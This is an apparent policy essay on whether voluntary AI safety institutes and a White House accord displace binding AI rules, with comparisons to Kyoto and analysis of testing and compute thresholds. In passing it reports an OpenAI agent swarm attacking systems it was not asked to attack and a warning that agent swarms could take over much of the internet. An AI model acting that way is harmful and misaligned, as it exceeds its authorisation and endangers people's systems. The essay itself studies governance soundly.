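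A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright. Just before the summit, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, promised that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for sound measurement methods in the Network.

If the Network were serving as an excuse, officials would probably say that governments were already dealing with the issue. Vance and Kratsios instead argued that rules would hold back a valuable industry and that foreigners should not make them. Neither argument depends on having an institute. The Partnership's founders presented their alternative as the better approach, but Vance did not claim this for the Network.

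The American institute may pose a more direct problem for other countries' rules. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reorganised it in June 2025, he gave it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its officials can therefore argue against foreign rules with the authority of a technical agency, rather than displacing them by reassuring the public.

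### What changed after 2025?

Both governments redirected their institutes in 2025. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. In June Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

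These changes offer a rough test of whether the institutes were a substitute for binding rules or a step toward them. Once the institutes looked less like safety bodies, demand for binding rules should have risen if the institutes had been a substitute, and fallen if they had been a step. Events in the United States fit neither prediction well.

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that senators were trying to stop states from regulating AI for ten years in the same week that the small American agency was renamed. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 a month later, and California passed a law on the most advanced models in September. Few of the people arguing over state laws seem to have cared much about the agency's name.

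The larger change came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state laws, but shifted remarkably after the announcement. Amodei gives similar reasons for changing his mind about pace: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack.

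Fear of a visible danger did more than any institution to create demand for limits, as it did in West Germany when forests were dying. The institutes may have added to that demand by testing the models that caused the alarm.

The American institute could also still become a regulator, despite its redirection. Under the SAFE AI Act, it could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within limits and to maintain a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The institute, which now has no power to stop anyone, would become one of the most powerful technology regulators in the world, partly because it already exists and employs people who know how to test models.

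### A stronger candidate for displacement

Like the Network, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary arrangement that could make binding rules seem unnecessary. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "nonbinding accord", and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it carries no penalties.

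On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

The accord, much more than the Network, resembles the voluntary programmes that reduced support for regulation in experiments on voters, officials and activists. The effect was strongest when a whole industry took part, and the accord covers most of the leading American developers. The president signed it, so voters are far more likely to have heard of it than of a technical meeting in San Diego. A senator who opposes the MONITOR Act can now say that companies are already hiring auditors.

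So far the accord has not prevented stronger proposals. The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act both appeared in the same week as the companies' deadlines. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law, as one would expect if the accord were a step toward binding commitments. But introducing a bill is easy for a legislator. The accord's effect will be easier to judge when Congress has to vote, particularly if the companies meet their deadlines and opponents of the bills cite this as a reason to wait.

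Secrecy makes the voluntary American measures harder to assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August and had not published it by September. Outsiders have not seen the framework, so they cannot tell whether companies are following it. It also cannot reassure voters much, so it may do less to displace binding commitments than a well-publicised scheme would.

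### Members and non-members

If membership of the Network weakened governments' interest in binding rules, non-members should have stricter ones. Domestic law shows no such pattern.

| Government | In the Network? | Domestic rules on AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | AI Act, approved in May 2024 |
| South Korea | Yes | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| United States | Yes | No general federal law; California's law on advanced models dates from September 2025 |
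| United Kingdom | Yes | Law promised in 2024; institute still has no legal powers |
| China | No | Binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023 |
| India | No | Voluntary guidelines from November 2025 |

The Network includes the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules, and the United States, which has few. China and India are not members. India has few binding rules, while Chinese companies must assess the security of many public AI services and register them with the government. These requirements are largely about the content the services may produce.

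Kyoto allowed a more useful comparison, because some governments accepted targets for 2013 to 2020 and others refused. None of the governments in this table has accepted an international limit on how capable its companies' models may become, so comparing them can't show whether membership makes a government more or less likely to accept one.

Germany offers slight further evidence that institutes and binding rules do not replace each other. It signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but decided to create its own institute only in June 2026, after a public debate about the danger that Mythos posed to its banks. It did not press for a treaty in the meantime, and it chose to create the institute even though the EU's AI Act had bound it throughout.

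### Measurements that a treaty could use

On a more hopeful view, the Network's members are building the common testing methods that a treaty would need. Suppose a treaty prohibited models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the British institute found that a model could do this and the American one found that it couldn't, the treaty would break down at its first hard case. The institutes might disagree only because they phrased their questions differently or because one gave the model more time to work out its answers.

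The Network's 2026 guide addresses this kind of problem by advising evaluators to define what they want to learn, choose suitable tests, record their settings and score answers consistently. It also covers "capability elicitation", or finding ways to get a model's best performance, since a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Two of the Network's members have also written about related questions. Singapore's institute examined how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it, and Canada's considered how much evaluators should publish without giving away dangerous information.

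Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to recognise one another's results. Governments will rarely let foreign officials examine the inner workings of their companies' most sensitive models, so each institute would have to test its own country's models and trust the others' reports on theirs. That trust would depend on common methods. The institutes have also trained or recruited scarce experts, whom any future regulator would need. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies do.

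Some scholars think non-binding cooperation is as much as governments can manage for now. Scholefield and colleagues cite Klein and Patrick, who expect short-term progress to consist of non-binding agreements and shared principles that might lead to firmer agreements. On that view, pushing for a treaty too early would waste time on negotiations that would probably fail because of rivalry between the United States and China.

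But measurements lead to limits only if governments push for them, as they did for sulphur and ozone. The Network has no mandate to negotiate, and its most powerful member rejects global governance of AI. The Network's members took 26 months from the Seoul statement to produce their first guide to good practice. They spent some of that time learning how to test systems that kept changing, but that pace is slow for a field in which companies release several models a year.

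Staff at France's institute recommend that evaluators with limited resources first ask what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. The Network as a whole has no good answer to these questions, because no government has promised to do anything in particular if a test goes badly. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, finds the same question unsettled in the plans for the German institute, and thinks it matters far more than which city hosts the institute.

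The institutes' limited independence is a further weakness. In November 2026 PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that a White House office had recently asked staff at the American institute to report to it informally. Governments trusted the sulphur calculations because modelling centres on both sides of the Cold War took part. China is unlikely to accept a verdict on a Chinese model from officials who answer to the American president, and it may doubt their verdicts on American models too.

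### A cheap sign of action

The Network also looks like what Dimitrov calls an empty institution, because it meets regularly but has no powers. Membership requires little of a government, particularly one that already has an institute. The members have moved from "safety" towards "measurement", which, unlike "safety", does not imply a standard that a model might fail to meet.

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives a more favourable explanation, that the Network changed its focus to strengthen the science behind testing. Both explanations could be true. The new name made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and most of the leading developers are in the United States. The members may have agreed to drop a word from the name to keep access to those companies.

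The institutes' work is the strongest argument against calling them empty. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before their release. That is more than the Partnership could show. When a company fixes a vulnerability before release, the testing has been useful even if no treaty follows.

This doesn't settle whether cooperation is displacing binding commitments, because a useful body can reassure people more convincingly than a useless one. The people most likely to be reassured are the officials who work with the institutes and the politicians who fund them. Few voters know that the Network exists, and many want more than it offers. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI.

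Dependence on companies may do more harm than reassurance does. AISI needs access to unreleased models, and developers can withdraw that access. If it publicly called for binding limits, it would risk its relationship with the companies that would have to obey them. Even without a threat, staff would have a reason to be careful. A legal right of access would remove this problem, and it would be a fairly modest first law for a country that was not ready to limit development.

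### Where the climate comparison breaks down

The Partnership's critics could point to the exact commitments in Kyoto that they feared governments would abandon. AI has no such treaty, so the Network could only displace one that governments might otherwise have started to negotiate. That is harder to observe than a government withdrawing from a treaty, and the lack of withdrawals is weak evidence that it has not happened. The Network's effect is also easier to exaggerate, because anyone can imagine a strong treaty and blame the Network for its absence.

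AI risk is also much harder to measure than emissions. Burning a tonne of coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, but Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's score. They quote AISI's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is easier than helping someone make a weapon.

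To see what this would mean for a treaty, suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 9 of them but also 18 of the 90 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Cleared by the test | 1 | 72 | 73 |

Only about one in 73 of the cleared models is dangerous, which is fairly reassuring. But a treaty that paused every flagged model would stop two harmless models for each dangerous one. Any developer with a flagged model could plausibly claim that it was harmless, and the developer's government would have a strong incentive to agree.

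The amount of computation used in training is easier to count, so most treaty proposals start from it. But it is only a rough guide to danger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold range. By contrast, governments arguing over Kyoto targets disagreed about a few percentage points of a quantity they all measured in the same way.

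A computing limit also becomes looser over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today will take about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years and fall below a threshold set at today's figure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever power station it comes from. To keep the computing threshold up to date, one proposal would have governments review it at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force.

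This speed makes delay more harmful. Australia lost none of its first Kyoto target period by ratifying late, but a year is a long time in AI. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He runs a company that sells AI and has called for rules that would also bind its competitors, but he would gain little from frightening his own customers. If he is roughly right, an arrangement that postponed binding rules by a year could do serious harm, even if it later helped produce good ones.

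AI has few developers, which should make a binding limit easier to enforce than one on carbon dioxide. Emissions come from billions of vehicles, buildings and factories, whereas six companies were enough for the White House accord. Training the largest models also takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, which makes it easier to detect. Enforcement would still depend on the countries with those chips agreeing to the limit. But a small industry can also organise a voluntary scheme that covers nearly every developer, which could weaken demand for a binding limit.

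Finally, research on AI safety can speed up the AI development that a treaty might be meant to slow. Advice on getting the best performance from a model helps an evaluator find hidden dangers, but it can also help a developer improve a product. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Amodei acknowledges a related tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a company that stays ahead to set a good example also accelerates the field. The Network probably contributes little to this acceleration, because developers know their models better than the institutes do and the first guide mostly covered testing methods that many developers already used.
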